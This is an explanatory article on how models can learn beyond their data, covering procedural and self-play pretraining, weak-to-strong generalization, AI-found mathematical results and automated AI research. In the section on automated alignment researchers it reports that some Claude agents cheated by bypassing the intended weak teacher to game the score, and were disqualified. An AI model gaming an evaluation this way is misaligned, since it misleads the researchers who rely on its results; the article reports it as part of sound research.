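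Another experiment tested one way in which a model can learn something that the program behind its data doesn't contain. The writer of a murder mystery can choose the murderer first, but a reader has to work out who it is from the clues. Similarly, a program made a random table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow another, then used it to generate a sequence. The model saw the sequence and only part of the table. It learned to use that part and estimate the rest from the sequence, although the program never had to estimate anything. Epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when the model saw all of it or none.

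Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. A model could learn a lot of structure, such as thousands of facts about colliding patterns in rule 54, and have no use for it. In one experiment, they trained some models on chess records that gave the moves and then the final position, and others on records that gave the final position first. The second order is harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After some further training, models that had learned from it were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Among the natural data they compared, text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, in which over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. This fits the observation that pretraining on text helps with a wide range of tasks, but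 text and images differ in many other ways.

### Brackets, grids and artificial images

Before anyone defined epiplexity, researchers were already training vision models on fractals and other artificial images drawn by simple programs. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* that networks trained on such images learned features that transferred well to real photographs. One explanation is that the images share statistical properties with natural scenes, such as looking similar at different scales.

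For language models, researchers have often used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. A simple one consists of balanced brackets of several kinds. After "( [ { }", the next closing bracket has to be "]", so a model must skip the completed pair and match the most recent bracket still open.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tested whether this teaches a more general skill. They gave small models a list of 30 pairs of symbols followed by the first symbol of one pair, and the models had to return its partner. Training the models on brackets beforehand raised accuracy from 10% to 98%. Other procedures helped with other tasks, such as addition. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within the training sequences, so it came from the order of the symbols, not how often each appeared.

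The researchers then trained larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, first on procedures such as sorting a list or removing duplicates and then on ordinary data. With this short first stage, models needed 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics to reach the same loss. In experiments that kept the ordinary data the same, adding as little as 0.1–0.3% procedural data improved the results.

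Lee and colleagues used a 12 by 12 grid in which each cell has one of ten states. A small neural network with random weights is the rule for updating the grid. Every training sequence uses a new network, so the model can't memorise one rule and has to infer each from the steps it has seen. The researchers removed the most repetitive sequences by keeping only those that a standard compression program couldn't shrink to half their size.

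They trained language models on 164 million tokens of these sequences before ordinary pretraining. The 1.6- and 3-billion-parameter models ended with a perplexity about 4–6% lower than models without this first stage, and they reached the same loss 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. In one comparison, the sequences worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. Scores on ability tests improved less consistently. On school mathematics problems, pass@32 rose from 36.6% to 37.9%, while on varied reasoning tasks, pass@4 rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

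Artificial data can still contain human input. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) tests grammars, cellular automata, music and protein sequences as a first stage of training. The grammars' rules come from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences whose structure linguists marked by hand, and people composed the music. For the cellular automata, people chose only the rules and settings.

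### Learning from random programs

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) asks whether a model can be pre-trained for data of any kind before anyone knows what the data will be. The argument starts with one monkey hitting typewriter keys at random and another doing the same at a computer that runs whatever it types. Suppose the goal is the first million digits of π and each keyboard has 100 keys. The typewriter monkey has to hit a million correct keys in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If a 200-character program prints the digits, the other monkey succeeds with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Neither would succeed in practice, but running random programs is vastly more likely to produce patterned data than typing random characters is.

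This idea goes back to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives shorter ones more weight. It can't run on a real computer, but a network can learn to approximate it. *Learning Universal Predictors* did this by training networks on the outputs of random programs for universal Turing machines, which can carry out any computation given enough time and memory.

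The no-free-lunch theorem seems to rule out a method that helps with everything. Bloem accepts the theorem but avoids its conclusion by assuming that the data come from a computational process combined with some randomness. If m is the probability distribution that results from running random programs, and program c has a probability p(c) of being chosen, then

log₂ 1/m(x) ≤ log₂ 1/P_c(x) + log₂ 1/p(c)

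P_c(x) is the probability that program c produces the data x. The last term is the most that a predictor based on m can lose by not knowing in advance which program produced the data. If c had a one-in-a-million chance of being chosen, the loss is at most 20 bits, no matter how much data there is. But if describing the source takes a billion bits, the loss is only guaranteed to be at most a billion bits, a guarantee that is useless for most real datasets.

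Bloem fed random characters through a neural network with random weights, producing partly predictable text, and then passed some of that text through more random networks. A transformer trained only on this output did better than chance on six simple datasets. On some it beat a Markov model, which predicts each character from up to five before it, using counts from the same sequence. Larger transformers did better, and the training also helped when they later learned from real data.

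### Self-play with a universal computer

Bloem's random networks don't change as the model learns. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced them with a second model that learns what to generate. Both models are transformers that start with random parameters. The generator writes programs, and the learner predicts their output.

The programs are written in a variant of Brainfuck, a language with eight instructions that act on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The instructions move along the row, add or subtract 1, read a random number, output a number, and start or end a loop. For example, the program `+[.++]` adds 1 to a cell, then repeatedly outputs the number and adds 2, which produces 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. With unlimited time and memory, the language could express any computation.

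An untrained network would almost never write a working Python program, but every string of these instructions runs, because the computer ignores unmatched brackets, joins the ends of the row into a circle, and stops a program that takes too long. Self-play can therefore begin without example programs.

Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The researchers' code adds some from earlier rounds and altered copies of some that earned high rewards.
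2. The computer runs them all.
3. The learner adjusts its parameters to predict the outputs better, one byte at a time.
4. Reinforcement learning makes programs with above-average rewards more probable.

The researchers first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program could earn that reward by printing random numbers. Instead, they compare how a program's output would change the learner's parameters with how those parameters have changed since halfway through the training so far:

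r = |⟨g, Pδ⟩|

Here g is the gradient, which shows how the loss on the program's output depends on each parameter. δ is the difference between the old parameters and the current ones, and P adjusts for the different step sizes that the training algorithm uses. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose two parameters have changed by 0.3 and 0.1. If we leave out P, an output that would push them by 2 and 1 gets a reward of 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. An output that would push them by −1 and 3 gets a reward of 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × 3 = 0. An output that the learner already predicts perfectly would hardly push them at all. The reward should therefore favour programs that build on what the learner has recently learned.

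### Predicting text, pictures and DNA without having seen any

Cowsik and colleagues tested the learners on natural data without any further training. The scores below are in bits per byte, so lower is better, and guessing evenly among all 256 values would score 8. They come from groups of four models with a million parameters each:

| Test data | Self-play | Self-play with rewards shuffled among programs | Random programs |
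|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 5.96 | 7.75 |
| Photographs | 5.96 | 7.14 | 7.83 |
| 8-bit audio | 2.27 | 2.91 | 3.93 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 3.26 | 7.09 |
| DNA | 2.29 | 2.50 | 3.02 |

The self-play models did best on all five kinds of data. But shuffling the rewards so that they went to the wrong programs preserved about three-quarters of the improvement over random programs on text, and more than a third on photographs. Much of the benefit must therefore come from something other than rewarding the right programs, and the experiment doesn't show what that is.

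A score of 5.34 is also very poor for text, since Chinchilla's predicted loss would be roughly 0.7 bits per byte if its tokens averaged four bytes. The DNA score is less impressive than it looks, because the data contain only eight symbols: A, C, G and T in upper and lower case. Lower case usually marks long repetitive stretches, so a model could score a little over 2 bits by copying the case of the previous letter and guessing among the four bases.

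The main result is how the scores change with more computation. The researchers trained models of several sizes on up to 34 billion tokens of program output, and found that the loss on each kind of data followed

L = E + A/C^α

where C is computation and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. For web text α was 0.123, so ten times more computation removes about 25% of the loss above E. Published exponents for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, which correspond to 10–20%. Speech, images, melodies, code and DNA also followed such curves. However, a similar exponent doesn't mean a similar loss, because each method has its own E. The exponents are also imprecise. For the same photographs, α was 0.145 with the bytes in one order and 0.066 in another.

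Models trained on random programs from the same language improved much more slowly as computation increased. In 164 million of these programs, the researchers found arithmetic sequences like 1, 3, 5, 7, but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The self-play generator had produced all of these by round 512, generating about a thousand new programs per round. Fresh models did better on natural data when trained on programs from later in self-play, and the output of these later programs had higher epiplexity.

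Another comparison used random grammars. In one such grammar, a phrase could be either "ab" or another phrase with "a" before it and "b" after it, which gives ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Training on strings from these grammars worked better than self-play for text and code, where nested structure is common. Self-play worked much better for images, music and speech. It seems to be the more general method, but someone who knows what kind of data a model will face can still choose a better source.

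The self-play models also learned to pick up a task from examples in their input, without changes to their parameters. Given enough examples, they almost always reversed a string, followed a stack (a list where the last item added is the first removed) and looked up a symbol's partner correctly. With more examples, they also improved at adding two numbers. They first guessed common numbers, then copied earlier ones. After about four examples they began to get the last four binary digits of the sum right, and after eight, the first four as well. Models trained on random programs showed little of this ability, and models trained on grammars did well only at looking up partners.

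All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters and could read at most 4,096 bytes at a time, so nobody knows whether the curves continue at the scale of modern language models. Natural data also had some influence on the training, because the researchers set the learning rate, the batch size and two other settings by picking the values that gave the lowest loss on web text and DNA. If each setting had eight options, these choices would carry at most 12 bits, which is far too little to describe English, but they could still make a large difference to the results. The researchers also chose the reward after trying several others, and added ten shortcuts for patterns that are common in programs people write.

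### Contingent information and universal structure

To explain why a model can get better at predicting text it has never seen, Cowsik and colleagues divide what data can teach into two parts. Contingent information is specific to a particular world or dataset, such as Dante's birthplace or the spelling of "Florence". Universal structure recurs in many kinds of data, and includes copying, recursion and hierarchy. They split the data term in the Chinchilla formula accordingly:

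L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the number of parameters, D_c the amount of contingent information available to the model, and D_u the amount of universal structure. C is now a constant and no longer stands for computation. Natural text increases both D_c and D_u. Self-play increases only D_u, so the loss falls towards a higher limit that includes the loss due to missing facts.

The exponents for self-play are similar to those for ordinary training. The researchers cautiously take this as a sign that universal structure may account for an important part of what models gain from more natural data. The evidence is weak, because nobody has measured D_c or D_u separately and the exponents could be similar for other reasons. The formula also can't apply literally to a model with no contingent information, since dividing by D_c = 0 would make the loss infinite, so the researchers treat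 that term as a constant.

The distinction also shows where the data processing inequality still applies. Let W be the city where Dante was born, and let X be everything that goes into self-play: the computer's rules, the initial parameters and the random numbers. If nobody uses writing about Dante to choose any of these, X contains no information about W, and neither does anything computed from X. A random program could print "Dante was born in Florence", but another could just as well print "Dante was born in Rome", and further computation could not show which was right.

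A model therefore has to get facts about the world from the world, whether through text, measurements or a user's question. Computation might still reduce how much of this data it needs. Cowsik and colleagues trained a self-play model with 24.4 million parameters on natural data, alongside an otherwise identical model that started from random parameters. The self-play model finished learning after 320 million tokens of audio, compared with 496 million for the other, and after 421 million tokens of images, compared with 588 million. These figures don't include the computation used for self-play. By the end of training, the gap in loss was much smaller, as one would expect if natural data had also taught the second model most of the universal structure.

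## Can systems built from human input surpass the people who supplied it?

A model trained on the work of millions of writers can easily supply more facts than any one of them knows. Less obviously, a model could also do a task better than everyone whose work it copied. It learns to copy their mistakes too, but different people make different mistakes, so a model that combines their work can avoid many of them.

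### When errors cancel

Suppose nine people answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability 60%, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least five of them are:

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9−k), for k = 5 to 9

C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. The sum is about 73%, and with 101 people it would be about 98%. If each person were right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 would be right just 16% of the time. Shared errors can also remove the benefit of voting. If everyone is right about the same 60% of questions and gives the same wrong answers to the rest, a majority vote of a million people is still right only 60% of the time.

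If 60% of people say "yes", a model trained on these answers learns to give "yes" a probability of 60%. If it picks its answers with those probabilities, it does no better than one person. Lowering the temperature, τ, makes the most common answer more likely. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.1, the 60% becomes 98%, so the model nearly always gives the majority's answer.

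Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this on chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board or the rules. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, a second from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score about 95% against them.

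The third model didn't surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues think the stronger players' moves weren't varied enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random blunders, and a vote removes those blunders. But a 1500 player may not resemble a 2000 player with random blunders, because 1500 players mostly miss the same things. The researchers did find less variety in the higher-rated groups' moves, though they could measure it only in positions that came up often.

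Lowering the temperature helped the 1000-rated model most in a small number of positions. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by over 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Combining what different people know

A model can also surpass its sources when each of them knows something different. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this with a network of facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who wrote short texts about these facts, trained language models on the texts and tested three ways to do better than any one expert:

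- **Cancelling errors.** With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly. Wrong answers were spread over many alternatives, so the right one was usually still the most common.
- **Choosing the right expert.** Some experts knew only 1% of the facts, but wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough of them, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.
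- **Joining facts.** One expert might know where Anna works and another which city that company is in. Asked for the city where Anna works, a question no expert could answer, the model was right 34% of the time on such questions, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised this to over 60%.

In all three cases, somebody had already written down every fact the model needed. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

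### A strong student with a weak teacher

A vote needs many sources, but a model can sometimes surpass a single teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, then used its predictions, mistakes included, as labels for a much larger one. The small model stood in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers at OpenAI also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and calculated the performance gap recovered:

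PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 0.5.

On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 model with a teacher at about GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the gap. Adding a loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student. On chess puzzles, the smallest teachers produced almost no recovery. When the task was to predict which chatbot answer people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

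The student can do this because of what it learned in pretraining. It may already represent the difference between true and false statements, in which case even flawed labels are enough to show which difference the task is about. Awano and Suzuki prove a version of this for small networks in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). Their student starts out knowing a set of s directions that contains the right one, in a space of d dimensions. It then needs about s^1.5 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With s = 100 and d = 10,000, that is 1,000 examples, whereas a learner without this knowledge would need at least 10,000.

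So the student surpasses its teacher, but not necessarily everyone whose work it learned from. Burns and colleagues point out that the student's pretraining text included work by people who were good at these tasks. A system better than all people would have no examples of work at its own level to draw on, and its best abilities might be harder to bring out.

Later work has found other limits. In tests on images, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share recovered fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that the teacher has to be fairly accurate and that the student shouldn't train on the teacher's labels for too long. Burns and colleagues had already seen students improve early in training and then start to copy their teachers' errors.

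A weak model can be a better teacher than the people it learned from. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters learned from 30% of a set of human preferences, then labelled the remaining examples. Larger models trained on its labels, with more weight on the confident ones, scored 56.6% on average, compared with 53.9% for models trained on the human labels. One explanation is that the small model averaged out individual raters' errors, as the chess models did with blunders. But the scores came from another model, which may share some of the small model's biases.

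### The unit distance conjecture

Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test, because nobody has published a solution to them. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With neighbouring points one unit apart, nine points in a row give 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that a large grid with carefully chosen spacing gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant and the c/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

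In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny at ordinary sizes, since n^0.014 reaches 10 only when n is about 10⁷¹. It still disproves the conjecture, which required δ to shrink to zero as n grows.

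The points of Erdős's grid can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, whose elements form a grid in many dimensions. Some elements have size exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to a point moves it one unit in each coordinate, so the old and new points are still one unit apart when the grid is flattened onto a plane. The model found number systems with so many of these elements that the flattened grid has more pairs of points one unit apart than Erdős's grid does with the same number of points.

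People had supplied most of the ingredients for the proof. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians trace crucial ideas to earlier work, including a theorem by Golod and Shafarevich that guarantees suitable number systems exist. A Lean version of the proof, described in *Beyond the Library* (2026), is 14,831 lines long and takes only two earlier results as given. OpenAI's staff had chosen the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions, and people checked and rewrote the proof.

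The new step was to let the number of dimensions grow while keeping the coordinates within a fixed limit. Sawin explains that people may have missed this because the natural way to extend Erdős's grid is to pick one number system and take more and more points from it. That gives Erdős's bound again for every choice of system, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help.

The model found a counterexample that no person had found, though people probably could have found it if they had looked. Most experts believed the conjecture and tried to prove it. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the group would have found a counterexample if it had spent the same time searching. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, says that a human discoverer would have had to doubt Erdős, persist with an unpromising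 approach and know the relevant number theory.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes in n numbers and returns n numbers, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks the space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. A function can be reversible near every point without being reversible as a whole. For example, e^z is reversible near every point, but it sends both 0 and 2πi to 1. The Jacobian conjecture held that a polynomial map is reversible as a whole if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

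In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Computer checks in two proof languages appeared almost at once. People therefore contributed the conjecture, the decision to try it and some guidance, but nobody had found such a map before.

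The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows that an answer can be much harder to find than to check. Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that it is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up by brute force. It is also hard to trace to earlier ideas. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that a few simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not their coefficients.

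### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is about the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which would limit how unevenly the primes can be spread.

In August 2026 a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the model failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, using methods that mathematicians had developed over decades. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself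 was no closer to being solved. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that an AI system proved a weaker version in October and that human experts then worked through the proof.

On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found while working with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof checkers.

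Claude had the statement of the problem, a huge literature, Lean and a mathematician to work with. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". No person had found a proof in 167 years. But nobody has read the whole of Claude's proof, so it is much harder to tell which of its ideas are new than it was for the unit distance proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

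The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI's proof doesn't. Mathematicians are still better at explaining why a theorem is true, but the proof's lack of insight doesn't make the theorem any less certain. A system can surpass people at establishing results before it surpasses them at explaining those results.

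### Taking over the designers' part

All three mathematical results came from models that people had designed. Systems now do some of the design work as well. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind had a program learn the rule that turns rewards into changes in an agent's parameters. People normally write this rule by hand, as they did with GRPO. The method has three steps:

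1. Many agents play different video games. Each agent's network outputs a probability for every action, along with some extra predictions whose meaning nobody has specified.
2. A second network, the meta-network, looks at what the agents did, predicted and earned. It then gives them targets, and they adjust their parameters to match.
3. The training program changes the meta-network so that agents that follow its targets earn more.

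The rule learned from 57 Atari games beat the best human-designed rules on those games. It also beat existing methods on a separate collection of games it had never encountered. But people chose the games, which came with scores, designed both networks, and trained the meta-network with an ordinary handwritten rule. They still contributed by setting up the process that produced the new rule, though they didn't write that rule themselves.

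Language models can work on less tightly defined research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. Two human researchers first spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap. The Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

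The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. People gave each agent a vague starting direction, which helped because without one the agents all settled on similar ideas. Giving them a detailed workflow made them do worse. People also supplied a server that scored every attempt using the correct answers, which nobody would have when supervising a system beyond human ability.

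The best method didn't work equally well elsewhere. It recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in programming, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Anthropic's researchers caught and disqualified these attempts. They expect the main difficulty in such research to shift from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit.

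In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Claude trained models to reduce ten known kinds of misbehaviour. The comparison group was larger, with 28 people who had each published on the problem they worked on. The researchers caution that stronger or better-motivated experts might have done better, and that the results may not extend to work without a clear measure of success.

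In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that its models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude models provided the ratings behind this estimate, so it could overstate Claude's share. Humans also supervised the work, and the estimate doesn't show how much progress would remain without them.

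### Above the best human data

If models take over most AI research, they will eventually need to learn things that no person can teach them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that this will slow but not stop a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI algorithms without much more hardware.

Forethought's first concern is what it calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that anyone could get from human experts or the things they have built. Developers can improve data that falls below the ceiling by filtering out bad text, hiring better experts or turning existing software into exercises, but AI systems have to construct any data above it because there is nothing better to collect. Forethought thinks they can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving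 it, and because a model given more time to reason can write a better example than it would produce at once.

The second concern is a "paradigm tax" on new techniques. Models understand the Transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations, programs and forum answers about it. A technique that an AI system has just invented has no such material. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes asking Claude about the Jacobian counterexample a few days after it appeared. Claude replied that no counterexample existed. A web search can supply a missing fact like that, but skill with a new technique takes many varied examples. Forethought expects AI systems to write those examples themselves, which would take some time and computation.

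To show why progress could still accelerate, suppose each round of improvement takes half as long as the one before. The table gives the length of each round in months:

| Round | No handicap | Every round takes 50% longer | The handicap doubles each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 18 |

Forethought assumes something like the middle column, because every new technique lacks a human literature to about the same degree. In that case, progress is slower but still speeds up. If each generation of techniques were much harder to learn without human examples than the last, the acceleration could disappear. But Forethought also gives a reason to expect learning to become easier, because systems will get better at learning from little data. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

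Forethought would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. Patel and Han's estimates, a 12-fold gain from better text and a 3.7-fold gain from better model designs, allow a rough check. Text accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain, counted in doublings. If text stopped improving at the ceiling and designs improved as before, the same progress would take nearly three times as long. To keep the delay under a factor of two, text would have to keep improving at about a quarter of its old pace. That seems achievable in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, but less certain in judging which research questions are worth pursuing.

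These figures come from small models, so they may exaggerate the importance of text. Forethought also notes that data in many areas has already been approaching the ceiling. If progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. But Forethought's conclusion is only about data, and it says a shortage of computation could very plausibly stop the acceleration.

### Separating inheritance from invention

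The mathematician Timothy Gowers, another of the nine who examined the unit distance proof, suggests measuring how far a discovery is from what experts already know. Imagine giving an expert a series of hints. If k bits of hints are enough for the expert to rebuild the proof in time t, its difficulty is roughly

2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities, so a 20-bit hint replaces about a million attempts. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, which is nominally one bit but is worth more because it would have surprised most experts. Gowers guesses that the whole series of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than the one for a celebrated human proof of a related conjecture of Erdős's. By this measure, the model made a real but modest advance on the existing literature. Nobody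 has yet turned the idea into a practical test.

Another approach is to train a model only on material written before a discovery. Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has proposed training one only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). The training data would still include the slight mismatch between Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory, the geometry of curved spaces, and Einstein's proposal that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. But nobody had yet combined these into general relativity, so the model couldn't have copied the answer.

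Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a language model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested it on the programming language Python, which appeared 60 years later. With a few example programs in its prompt, it solved some simple problems, mostly in one line or by slightly changing an example. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Its training data had no text about computers, though this was a very small step.

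Michael Hla (2026) trained a smaller model on text from before 1900 and showed it the results of experiments that led to modern physics. Some of its answers described light as coming in definite amounts of energy, an early idea of quantum theory, although Hla considered the model too small to reason properly. Gowers's measure suggests a further problem, which is that someone who already knew what the experiments led to chose which ones to show the model, and that choice gave it a hint.

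A failure would be hard to interpret too, because there is so little old text. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, limited data adds about 0.14 to the loss of a model trained on 260 billion tokens, more than four times as much as for one trained on 14 trillion. Scanning errors in old books make the problem worse. A model might therefore fail to derive general relativity because it never learned to reason well, rather than because imitation can't lead to discovery. A success could be misleading because later knowledge can get into the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. The model that Levine and colleagues trained knew some details of the Second World War.
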